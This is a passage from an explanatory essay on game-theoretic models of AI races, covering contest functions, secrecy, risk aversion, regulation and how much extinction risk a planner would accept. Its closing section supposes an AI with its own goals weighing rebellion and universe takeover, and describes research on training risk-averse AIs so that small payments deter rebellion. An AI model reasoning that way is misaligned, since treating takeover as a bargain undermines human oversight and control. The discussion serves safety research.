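with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level states choose a safety level of about 0.22 when σ is 0.1 and 0.44 when σ is 0.2. They take full precautions once σ reaches 0.45. As σ approaches 0, so does safety, which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues found for a tie.

As luck increases, the danger at first falls more slowly under private information than under public information, because most of the danger under private information comes from weak states taking risks, and a little luck hardly changes their chances or behaviour.

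Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that, for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6 (σ below about 0.17) and safer when it is lower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses two noise values, and publishing capabilities would make its race more dangerous if σ is 0.1 but safer if σ is 0.2. When luck decides almost everything, the states take full precautions whether or not capabilities are public.

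This changes the advice from the 2013 model. Armstrong and colleagues suggested secrecy when enmity is high, but Emery-Xu and colleagues show that openness can be safer even between bitter rivals if a small lead doesn't decide the race. But in both models, states that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases:

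| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the space race, for example, the United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried and put its own satellite in orbit four months later, after one failed attempt. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

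These cases fit the model but don't test it very well. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate its predictions, and the cases differ in many ways besides information and the size of the gap. South Africa, for example, may have avoided a race because its neighbours could not have built nuclear weapons anyway.

### Where a real probability could come from

A sports league produces hundreds of results from which to estimate how much a stronger team's advantage is worth. Even then, Jia and colleagues warn of problems with the data and with telling cause from effect. For instance, a team may try harder because it expects to win. A race to superintelligence would happen once, so there would be no earlier races to learn from.

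A modeller therefore has to get the numbers from elsewhere. Measured leads between AI developers might help estimate the capability gap, but they don't show how much the outcome still depends on luck. Under the logistic rule, a lead of 0.3 gives a 95 per cent chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and an 82 per cent chance when σ is 0.2.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how certain the experts sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast quite accurately how long a bomb would take, and the race had become more decisive and more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere, with luck mattering most for new kinds of technology and least for improved versions of old ones.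 A modeller can use this to decide whether to set decisiveness higher or lower, but not to choose an exact value, and confident experts can be wrong.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* bases its 15 per cent risk of disaster on surveys of AI researchers, but its values for the noise, σ, are only illustrative. It describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because the two probabilities of winning always add up to 1, so one racer always succeeds. Raising σ only brings their chances closer to even. A model of a technology that may be impossible needs an outcome in which nobody wins, like the one in the random-arrival rule.

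The trade-off between safety and speed also needs evidence. The worked example assumed that accepting a 15 per cent risk of disaster helps a racer as much as a capability lead of 0.15. Jensen and colleagues let this trade-off vary, and allow for cases where it disappears or reverses. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. A racer that gained nothing by skipping precautions would have no reason to skip them, whatever the contest function.

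### Misjudging the odds

Racers act on what they believe their chances to be, and their mistakes can affect safety in different directions.

Suppose that A has an enmity of 0.5, is level with B and expects B to pause. A thinks σ is 0.1, but it is really 0.2. Pausing gives A an expected utility of 0.75. A calculates that racing would give it 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.5, or about 0.79, so it races. Its true expected utility from racing is 0.58 + 0.32 × 0.5, or about 0.74. Because A overestimated how much haste would help, it has accepted a 10 per cent risk of disaster and has a slightly lower expected utility than if it had paused. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could lead states to take unnecessary risks.

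Underestimating one's own position can be just as dangerous. In the earlier example, where the leader has an advantage of 0.3 and σ is 0.1, racing would lower the leader's chance of a safe victory from 95 to 84 per cent. But if the leader wrongly believed that the race was level, it would expect racing to raise that chance from 50 to 70 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a mistake of this kind in the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by revealing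 its true capabilities in a way the Americans could trust. But misjudgement can't fully explain the race, since the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

Overconfidence about its own capability can make a racer more careful. In the private-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.4 should choose a safety level of about 0.27. If it believes its capability is 0.8, it chooses 0.53, as a team that strong should. Overconfidence about safety has the opposite effect. In the model used by Jensen and colleagues, a player with this overconfidence believes that a small investment is enough to prevent a disaster.

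A racer can also be wrong about what its rival believes. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state that thinks luck will largely decide the race might still cut corners because it believes its rival thinks otherwise. In the model, cutting precautions is a reasonable response to a rival that is about to do the same, but if both states have misread each other, both cut them unnecessarily.

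## What risk aversion changes in a race with one winner

In the simplest winner-take-all race, a risk-averse company or state would behave exactly like a risk-neutral one, racing no more carefully.

Suppose that a race can end only in victory or defeat. A racer whose plan gives it a probability p of winning has an expected utility of

EU = p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(lose) = u(lose) + p × [u(win) − u(lose)]

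No plan can change the utility of winning or the utility of losing, so for anyone who prefers winning, expected utility rises with p, the chance of victory. The best plan is therefore the one with the highest p. If the winner holds all the control and the loser a tenth of it, expected utility is 0.1 + 0.9p for a racer with linear utility and about 0.32 + 0.68p for one with square-root utility. Both prefer a 60 per cent chance of winning to a 50 per cent chance.

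A risk-averse racer usually gives up some of the best outcome, or some chance of it, to avoid the worst. When the only outcomes are winning and losing, a racer can reduce its chance of losing only by raising its chance of winning, so risk-averse and risk-seeking racers make the same choice. This holds only if there is no third outcome, such as a disaster, and the racer spends nothing it would like to keep.

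### How caution becomes lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues' model has three outcomes, so an attitude to risk can make a difference there. But the attitude is already part of the enmity, e, and we can work out how much of it. Suppose that the winner's share of control is 1, the loser's is k, and everyone's is 0 after a disaster. Putting a racer's utilities on the usual scale, with disaster at 0 and its own victory at 1, gives

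e = [u(1) − u(k)] / [u(1) − u(0)]

Let k be 0.1. If utility is linear, enmity is 0.90. If utility is the square root of control, losing is worth about 0.32 and enmity is 0.68. If utility is the square of control, which makes the racer risk-seeking, losing is worth only 0.01 and enmity is 0.99. For two teams with μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues derived a disaster probability of 1 − 1/(2e), where e is enmity. That is 44 per cent with linear utility, 27 per cent with the square root and 49 per cent with the square.

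The table below repeats this illustration for other values of the loser's share. Each cell gives the enmity, with the probability of disaster in brackets.

| Loser's share of control | Linear | Square root | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (50%) | 1.00 (50%) | 1.00 (50%) |
| 0.01 | 0.99 (49%) | 0.90 (44%) | 1.00 (50%) |
| 0.1 | 0.90 (44%) | 0.68 (27%) | 0.99 (49%) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 (33%) | 0.50 (0%) | 0.94 (47%) |

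Risk aversion makes these teams safer because it raises the value of a modest share of the prize relative to the whole. A risk-averse team therefore has more to lose if an AI ruins everyone and less to gain by overtaking a careful rival.

In the top row, the shape of the utility function makes no difference, because a loser who keeps nothing is as badly off as the victim of a disaster. Anyone who thinks living under a rival is better than dying, as many people would, cares about something besides control, and the modeller has to include that in the payoffs before risk aversion can have any effect.

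Logarithmic utility causes the opposite problem. The logarithm of control falls without limit as control approaches 0, which makes disaster infinitely bad. To get a usable answer, a modeller has to set a floor by treating disaster as if it left the racer a small amount of control. The result depends heavily on this floor, which nobody can measure. If the loser's share is 0.1 and the floor is 0.01, enmity is 0.5 and the two teams take full precautions. If the floor is raised to 0.05, enmity is 0.77 and the probability of disaster is 35 per cent.

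Two racers can also behave identically for different reasons. In the table, a team with square-root utility that expects to keep 1 per cent of control after losing has the same enmity as a team with linear utility that expects to keep 10 per cent, so their choices in the race would not reveal which was which. An estimate of a team's enmity based on the gambles it would accept already includes its risk aversion, and adjusting for risk aversion again would count it twice.

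When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the runner-up's enmity, which in turn depends on the runner-up's attitude to risk. With a capability gap of 0.4 and a loser's share of 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.58 if the runner-up has square-root utility, but only 0.44 if the runner-up has linear utility.

Risk aversion can make a race more dangerous if enmity is above 1, meaning that a racer considers defeat worse than disaster. Disaster then ranks between winning and defeat, and a concave utility function raises its value relative to both. For example, a team that feared permanent subjugation more than extinction would become more willing to risk extinction as it became more risk-averse.

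### Why a laggard gambles

A risk-averse racer may still choose a risky project. Suppose the leader's project will score 60 and the laggard's safe project will score 50, with the higher score winning. The laggard could switch to a project with a 40 per cent chance of scoring 70 and a 60 per cent chance of scoring 20. Its average score would fall from 50 to 40, but its chance of winning would rise from zero to 40 per cent. If winning and losing are the only outcomes, any laggard that prefers winning should switch, however risk-averse it is.

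The leader should do the reverse. Suppose it could switch to a project with an 80 per cent chance of scoring 80 and a 20 per cent chance of scoring 40. Switching would raise its average score from 60 to 72. But if the laggard stays at 50, switching would also cut the leader's chance of winning from 100 to 80 per cent.

The same logic holds when every project is uncertain. Suppose that both scores follow bell curves and that the laggard is behind by an average of m. Its chance of winning is

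Φ(−m/S)

where S is the standard deviation of the difference between the scores, a measure of how widely that difference varies, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. As S grows, the laggard's chance rises towards one half and the leader's falls towards one half. If the racers are level, m is 0, and a wider spread changes neither racer's chance.

S depends on how uncertain each project is and on how closely the two projects resemble each other:

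S² = a² + b² − 2rab

Here a and b are the standard deviations of the two scores, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the laggard is 10 points behind and both standard deviations are 10. If the scores are independent, the laggard wins 24 per cent of the time. Switching to an approach with a standard deviation of 30 would raise this to 38 per cent, and would still be worthwhile if it lowered the laggard's average score by another 5 points. If the laggard instead copied the leader's approach closely enough to raise the correlation to 0.9, it would win about 1 per cent of the time. So the laggard should try something different, and the leader should copy whatever the laggard tries. Sailors who are ahead in a two-boat race often follow the other boat's course for this reason.

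In a large field, even an average team can benefit from a gamble. Each of ten equal teams has a 10 per cent chance of winning, because it has to beat the best of nine rivals. If only one team switches to an extremely uncertain project with the same average result, its chance approaches 50 per cent. If all ten switch, each has a 10 per cent chance again.

A team's conduct is poor evidence of its attitude to risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with private information, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions even though all the teams have the same utilities. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that competition can lead even two equally placed, patient, risk-neutral firms to take excessive risks.

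Gambling on an uncertain project is also different from gambling with everyone's safety. A new research approach may fail harmlessly, and then the laggard simply loses. If the new approach might cause a disaster, the laggard's enmity matters again. Suppose that the leader's safety level is t and that the gamble gives the laggard a probability q of winning with a safety level of s. The laggard should compare

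(1 − e)t with qs + (1 − q)(1 − e)t

The gamble is better whenever s is greater than (1 − e)t. The probability q cancels out, so a gamble that is unlikely to win needs to be no safer than one that is likely to win. If the leader's AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the loser's share is 0.1, a laggard with linear utility would gamble on any AI with more than a 9 per cent chance of being safe. A laggard with square-root utility would require more than 28 per cent. Both thresholds are alarmingly low, but the risk-averse laggard's is about three times as high.

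### What contest theory proves about effort

Real racers also spend money, so their final wealth can take more than two values even without a disaster. A winner that has spent heavily ends up poorer than one that has spent little. Economists have studied this case since Arye Hillman and Eliakim Katz examined risk-averse contestants in 1984. The usual question is whether risk-averse contestants spend less than risk-neutral ones, and it has no general answer.

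To see why, take two identical players competing for a prize R under the ratio rule with m = 1. Each spends x, which it loses whether or not it wins. When they spend equally, one more unit of spending raises a player's chance of winning by 1/(4x). The benefit is this increase multiplied by the difference in utility between winning and losing. The cost is the utility of the extra unit, averaged over victory and defeat. Economists call the utility of one more unit of wealth marginal utility, and for a risk-averse player it falls as wealth rises. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

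x = (R/4) × (average marginal utility between the loser's and the winner's wealth) / (mean of the marginal utilities at those two end points)

A risk-neutral player has constant marginal utility and spends a quarter of the prize. A risk-averse player's spending depends on how marginal utility falls between the loser's wealth and the winner's. Suppose it is 1 at the loser's wealth and 0.2 at the winner's, so the mean of the end points is 0.6. If it drops steeply at first and then levels off, its average over the whole range might be 0.4, and each player would spend about 17 on a prize of 100 instead of 25. If it stays high for most of the range and then drops, the average might be 0.8, and each player would spend about 33. The second case could describe a firm that needs most of the prize to repay its debts and has little use for the rest.

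Economists call a player prudent if its marginal utility falls steeply at first and then more gently, as it does with square-root utility. Treich proves in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* that prudence is necessary and sufficient for risk aversion to reduce spending between two identical players, and still sufficient with more players. The reduction may be small. Under square-root utility, two players competing for a prize of 100 spend about 24 each if they each start with 100, and about 18 if they each start with only 30.

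Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, trace the ambiguity to two opposing effects of spending to win. More spending makes defeat more painful, which discourages a cautious player, but also makes defeat less likely, which encourages one. They contrast this with spending that enlarges the prize, which risk aversion always reduces because the player pays whether it wins or loses but benefits only if it wins, when it is already richer and extra money matters less. Suppose each unit spent adds 2.5 to the prize and the player has an even chance of winning. A risk-neutral player would spend the unit because it gets back 1.25 on average. A player whose marginal utility is twice as high in defeat would not, because the expected cost is 1.5, measured in units of the winner's marginal utility. A risk-averse lab might therefore still spend heavily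 on reaching superintelligence first while neglecting work that would only make victory more valuable.

The result can also reverse when only the winner pays for its efforts, as Meyer, Saving and colleagues (2018) find in *Risk and risk aversion effects in contests with contingent payments*. If utility is 0 after a defeat, the player maximises p × u(R − x), so the only drawback of spending more is that victory is worth less. A concave utility function makes that reduction matter less, because the last part of the prize adds relatively little utility. For a prize of 100 under the ratio rule, two risk-neutral players would each offer to pay 33 if they won, while two players with square-root utility would each offer 50. If one player had square-root utility and the other were risk-neutral, the first would offer about 47 and the second about 36, and the first would win 56 per cent of the time.

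The example fits a broader result. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, find that under limited liability, where there is a limit to how much a loser can lose, the more risk-averse contestant always has a better chance of winning. Without limited liability, that contestant may or may not have the better chance. If the contestants share the prize according to their efforts instead of competing for all of it, risk aversion has no effect on the outcome.

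In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's low safety level does harm only if the team wins. Low safety raises the winner's chance of disaster rather than shrinking its prize, and the table above shows that concave utility then makes teams safer or leaves them unchanged. The argument that risk-averse teams would cut safety more, because low safety does no harm if they lose, would apply more directly to a lab that raised money by promising investors part of its winnings. The lab would owe them nothing if it failed, so it might promise them more if it were risk-averse.

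### When the racers differ in their attitudes

Racers probably differ in how risk-averse they are. A standard assumption, constant absolute risk aversion, is that a player's attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on its wealth. Under this assumption, the less risk-averse of two otherwise identical players spends more. But Ireland (2004) studies contests in which the most aggressive player wins, and finds that more risk-averse players may sometimes be more aggressive, although greater risk aversion reduces the total.

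Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, allow for any number of players with different attitudes to risk. They prove that, under the ratio rule with m = 1, total spending is no higher than among risk-neutral players if all the players are prudent and none has more than an even chance of winning. The limit on the chance of winning excludes a race with a clear favourite, which a large lead would produce.

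They also show that risk-averse players drop out of a large contest. Each player has a dropout point, a level of total spending above which it stops competing. For a prize of 100, a risk-neutral player drops out when total spending reaches 100, while a player with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 drops out at about 63. Three identical risk-neutral players spend a total of about 67, so none of the more cautious players would spend anything, however many were present. With enough risk-neutral players, the average risk attitude in the population therefore has little effect on total spending.

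In *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, Cornes and Hartley (2000) describe a series of ever larger contests in which every player is risk-averse but total spending still approaches the full value of the prize. Risk aversion does reduce total spending when the contestants are identical, the case Hillman and Katz had studied. For example, identical players with a risk aversion of 0.01 would together spend about 63 per cent of a prize of 100 in a very large contest.

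Identical players can behave differently, so a difference in spending does not by itself show a difference in risk attitude. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples from 2008, ten players with the same concave utility function compete for a prize of 1. In one equilibrium, each player spends 0.0563. In others, any three of them spend 0.184 each and the remaining seven spend nothing.

These theorems describe contests in which a player that drops out loses nothing more. A lab or state that left an AI race would still be exposed to the risks of the winner's AI, which could be fatal. It might even stay in the race out of caution if it trusted its own precautions more than its rivals'.

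### A developer bolder than its regulator

Differences in risk aversion can also set a developer against the government that regulates it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model one developer and one regulator who initially agree on how likely a new technology is to be beneficial. As the developer advances the technology, it privately learns more about the harms and benefits. Development is irreversible, and the developer wants to take the technology further than the regulator does, possibly because it is less risk-averse.

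In one of their examples, developing the technology to level l is worth l if the technology is beneficial and −l if it is harmful. Both parties have constant absolute risk aversion. If a party with risk aversion γ believes that the technology is beneficial with probability b and expects to learn nothing more, its preferred level is

l = (1/2γ) × ln(b/(1 − b))

At a belief of 90 per cent, a developer with a risk aversion of 1 would stop at about 1.1, while a regulator with a risk aversion of 3 would want it to stop at about 0.37. They differ even though they agree about the facts and the monetary value of each outcome.

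The gap can become much more dangerous as the developer learns. Suppose accidents sometimes reveal that a technology is harmful, so a long period without accidents makes the developer more confident. In the example, the probability that a developer reaches level l with a harmful technology and no warning can fall as slowly as exp(−2γ_D l), where γ_D is the developer's risk aversion. The regulator's loss at that level grows as fast as exp(γ_R l), where γ_R is the regulator's risk aversion. If the regulator is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer, the loss can grow faster than the probability falls, and the regulator's expected loss then grows without limit as the highest possible level of development rises.

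Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that best protects the regulator in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn. The solution is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development, and a hard limit on how far development can go. Without a further tax, the developer stops early only when it is pessimistic enough to want to stop, and a more cautious regulator would then want to stop too. The hard limit restrains a developer that is just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator would stop. A tax that rises in proportion to development doesn't give this protection, because the developer may become optimistic enough to keep paying it. If the regulator also learns, it can move the limit as its beliefs change.

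This is a strong argument for hard limits where a regulator knows much less than the developer, but it is based on the worst case. A regulator with a good idea of what developers are likely to learn might do better with a more flexible rule. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model does not cover competition between developers, so it can't show what happens if a limit on one lab lets a lab in another country take the lead.

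### Other kinds of caution

So far, a racer's caution has come only from the curvature of its utility function, which gives it the same enmity whether it is ahead or behind. Other theories of choice explain caution differently, and some make it depend on the racer's position.

In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. People also tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Suppose that a gain is worth its square root and that a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose also that the winner has all the control and the loser has a tenth.

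A laggard that has accepted defeat has a reference point of 0.1. It would see victory as a gain and only disaster as a loss, and its enmity is 0.60. A leader that already counts on victory has a reference point of 1. It would see defeat and disaster as heavy losses of nearly equal size, and its enmity is 0.95. In the no-information race, the probability of disaster would be 17 per cent if both teams had a reference point of 0.1, and 47 per cent if both had a reference point of 1. Loss aversion can therefore make a leader desperate when a rival threatens to overtake it, and can do the same to a laggard that still expects to win.

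Dialogue Review argues that each superpower feared losing its own territory more than it wanted the other's. This fits loss aversion at least as well as it fits a concave utility function.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility leaves the utilities alone and changes how the racer uses the probabilities. Someone might value each extra share of control equally and still prefer 49 per cent of it for certain to an even chance of all of it. In Buchak's theory, such a person starts from the worst outcome and counts each possible improvement on it, but discounts the improvements that are uncertain. In the race, this gives

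g(1 − d) × (1 − e) + g(v) × e

where d is the probability of disaster, v is the probability of the racer's own safe victory and g is a function that describes its attitude to risk. If g(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If g(p) = p², the racer is risk-averse and an even chance counts for only a quarter. With only two outcomes, a racer of this kind still maximises its chance of winning, because g always rises with p. The same is true of a loss-averse racer with a fixed reference point.

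With three outcomes, this kind of caution affects laggards most. In the earlier example, two states can pause safely or race with a safety level of 0.85, and the noise, σ, is 0.1. The table shows how high a state's enmity would have to be for it to prefer racing when its rival pauses.

| Position | Ordinary expected utility | Risk-weighted, g(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 0.39 | 0.50 |
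| Behind by 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Ahead by 0.3 | never pays | never pays |

Under ordinary expected utility, the laggard is more easily tempted to race than a state level with its rival, because its small chance of winning means it runs only a small risk of causing a disaster. With risk weighting, the laggard is harder to tempt. Racing raises its chance of a safe victory from 5 to 16 per cent, but squaring the probabilities turns that into a rise from about 0.2 to 2.4 per cent, while the small risk of disaster counts nearly double.

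A racer can also be averse to not knowing the odds. Many people would rather bet on a known 40 per cent chance than on one that could be anywhere between 20 and 70 per cent. One way to model this is to have the racer judge each plan by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities it can't rule out. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model treats uncertainty about what the developer might learn in a similar way. A laggard that judges plans like this might choose a familiar project with a small, known chance of winning over a new one whose chance is probably larger but could be smaller. This is an exception to the two-outcome result, because the racer has no single probability of winning to maximise.

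In a race with a possible disaster, the effect depends on which odds are unknown. Suppose a leader with an enmity of 0.5 knows only that its lead is between 0 and 0.3, and the other figures are the same as in the table. It plans for the worst case, in which it has no lead. Racing then gives it 0.79 and pausing 0.75, so it races, even though pausing would be much better if its lead were 0.3 (0.98 against 0.85). A laggard with an enmity of 0.3 that might be anywhere from level to 0.3 behind also races, because it plans for the larger gap. It would pause if it knew it was level.

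If the leader is also unsure how dangerous haste is, the same rule can make it pause. Suppose the safety level of a hasty project could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.95. The worst case for racing then falls to 0.50, below the 0.75 from pausing, so the leader pauses.

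## Is control worth the same at every margin?

Every plan open to the racers so far has been a gamble. But if rivals can agree to share control, each can choose between gambling on full control and taking a guaranteed share, and the choice depends on how much that share is worth.

The simplest assumption is that utility is linear in control. If x is the share of control that an actor holds, from 0 to 1, this means that

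u(x) = a + bx

for some fixed a and some positive b. With u(0) set at 0 and u(1) at 1, this becomes u(x) = x. An extra percentage point of control is then worth the same to an actor that has 1 per cent as to one that has 90 per cent. It follows that, for any p, the actor is indifferent between a certain share p and a gamble that brings all the control with probability p and none otherwise.

If full control is worth 1, half the control is worth 0.5 under linear utility, about 0.71 under square-root utility, and 0.25 under squared utility. Utility can also saturate, levelling off so early that a small share of control brings nearly all the value.

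Control is useful mainly for what an actor can get with it. Its value is therefore linear only if an actor with twice the control can get twice as much of what it wants, and wants the second half as much as the first.

### People and states

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take over the world. The United States may have had such an advantage for some years after 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike, but the United States did not try to take over.

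Bostrom attributes such restraint partly to the diminishing returns that people and governments get from most resources. A state, for example, will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. Expected territory is the same either way, so an actor with linear utility would be indifferent to the bet and one with concave utility would refuse it. Bostrom argues that an AI need not have diminishing returns, and so might be more willing to gamble for control of the world.

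The argument is most convincing for a person whose wants take few resources to satisfy. Food, housing and medical care for one family use a tiny part of the world's resources. If a millionth of those resources gave someone 90 per cent of the utility of having them all, that person should not trade a guaranteed millionth for any gamble on the whole with less than a 90 per cent chance of success.

But refusing an exactly fair bet is weak evidence of how curved someone's utility is, since the slightest curvature is enough to make them refuse. Ordinary caution may not come from curvature at all. *weird things about money*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes a well-known calculation about a woman who turns down even bets of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $100,000. If curvature were her only reason, then with lifetime wealth of $90,000 she would also have to turn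 down an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion. Hardly anyone would do that, so people must have other reasons for refusing small bets. *weird things about money* suggests that working out whether a small bet is worthwhile can be more trouble than the bet is worth.

Bostrom lists other reasons why people and states hold back. Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, conspirators must fear being overthrown by each other, and conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm. Any of these could explain American restraint after 1945 without appealing to diminishing returns. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on the book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one commenter thought that the United States would have refused an even gamble between hegemony and destruction. Another doubted that a few atomic bombs could have defeated the Soviet Union,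 which had survived the losses of 1941 and 1942.

Diminishing returns to control also deter a racer from seeking more only if the attempt might fail. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation by pressing a button, without hurting anyone. If more control is worth even slightly more than less, that nation would gain by pressing the button, however concave its utility function.

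A state that wants security may not have diminishing returns to control, because it cares about whether it can resist an attack. If a secure nuclear deterrent makes a state safe with 30 per cent of the control, the rest adds little, and two such states can both be satisfied. But if a state needs 60 per cent to be safe, perhaps because AI has made the deterrent useless, an even split is worth little to either side, and each might prefer a risky attempt to get everything over accepting the split. The value of control to a security-seeking state therefore depends partly on whether technology favours attack or defence.

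### The extinction risk a planner would accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much the curvature of utility can matter in a model without a race. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides how long to use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of human extinction. Jones made up the 1 per cent figure for illustration.

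The utility of consuming an amount c in a year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where γ measures risk aversion and ū is a constant. When γ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the second term. The square root, with a γ of 0.5, is less curved than the logarithm. When γ is above 1, utility saturates, and even infinite consumption brings no more than ū.

In the earlier examples, disaster meant no control, so logarithmic utility made it infinitely bad. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of death at 0 and choosing ū so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, which matches American figures of roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for consumption per person.

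The planner should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Under logarithmic utility, this multiple rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is about 33 per cent. When γ is 2, the multiple reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57 per cent. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent. When γ is 3, the accepted risk is about 2 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner shouldn't use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

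In a second version, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the annual death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
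| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people's utility from consumption is already close to its upper limit. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk several times because the planner adds up years of life without diminishing returns. The same planner can therefore accept much more risk for longevity than for wealth. If the planner also gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2, but with longer lives it rises to 91 per cent.

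These figures are the risks a society would accept for itself, so we can't use them directly as the risks that rival labs or states would accept. Jones also notes that the planner regards a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Altruists

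An altruist may want control for the sake of others. If twice the resources can support twice as many good lives, and the altruist counts each life equally, then value is linear in resources, no matter how quickly one person's wants are met. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, notes that many people who prioritize the far future combine this kind of ethics with expected value theory, which ranks options by the average value of their outcomes.

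Wilkinson also describes a problem for this combination. Some probability distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, have tails so heavy that they have no average. If the value of humanity's future follows one of these, expected value theory can't compare the altruist's options. According to *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), the published version of the paper, this can happen even if no possible outcome has infinite value.

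Putting a ceiling on value creates its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a view "timid" if it refuses some gambles in which a slightly lower chance of success brings a vastly greater reward. They argue that timid views tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion and can make the best choice depend on events in distant parts of space and time that the choice can't affect. "Reckless" views, which accept such gambles, lead to conclusions like that of Pascal's wager, where a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

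Another argument for linearity comes from evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an act by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that anyone who accepts this theory should be risk-neutral, at least in moral decisions and under plausible assumptions about the world.

An impartial altruist can value control linearly and still not be eager to race, because they care how well the world's resources are used, and a rival might use them well too. Suppose the rival would do 80 per cent as much good as the altruist with each unit of control. An altruist with a share x then values the outcome at x + 0.8(1 − x), or 0.8 + 0.2x. Going from no control to full control adds only 0.2, while a disaster could destroy up to 1.

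### An AI with goals of its own

The standard example of an AI with a linear goal is one that wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn each unit of resources into the same number of them. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what it would take to stop such an AI from rebelling if it had an even chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If the whole universe has utility 1, the expected utility of rebellion is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the utility of getting half the universe for certain. Humans would therefore have to offer more than half the universe, and the AI might not believe so large a promise.

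The paper proposes training AIs to have concave utility instead, ideally of the form

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. This function can't rise above 1, so it hardly matters how much the universe is worth. Suppose α is 0.01, the AI has an even chance of taking over, and it thinks humans are 51 per cent likely to pay what they promise. A promise of x dollars is enough if

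0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which takes about $394.

If α is 10,000 times smaller, the AI looks almost risk-neutral in everyday decisions. It is roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. But about $3.94 million would still stop it from rebelling, a tiny sum compared with half the universe. Any smooth utility curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so you can't tell from small bets whether an AI, or anyone else, values control of the world linearly.

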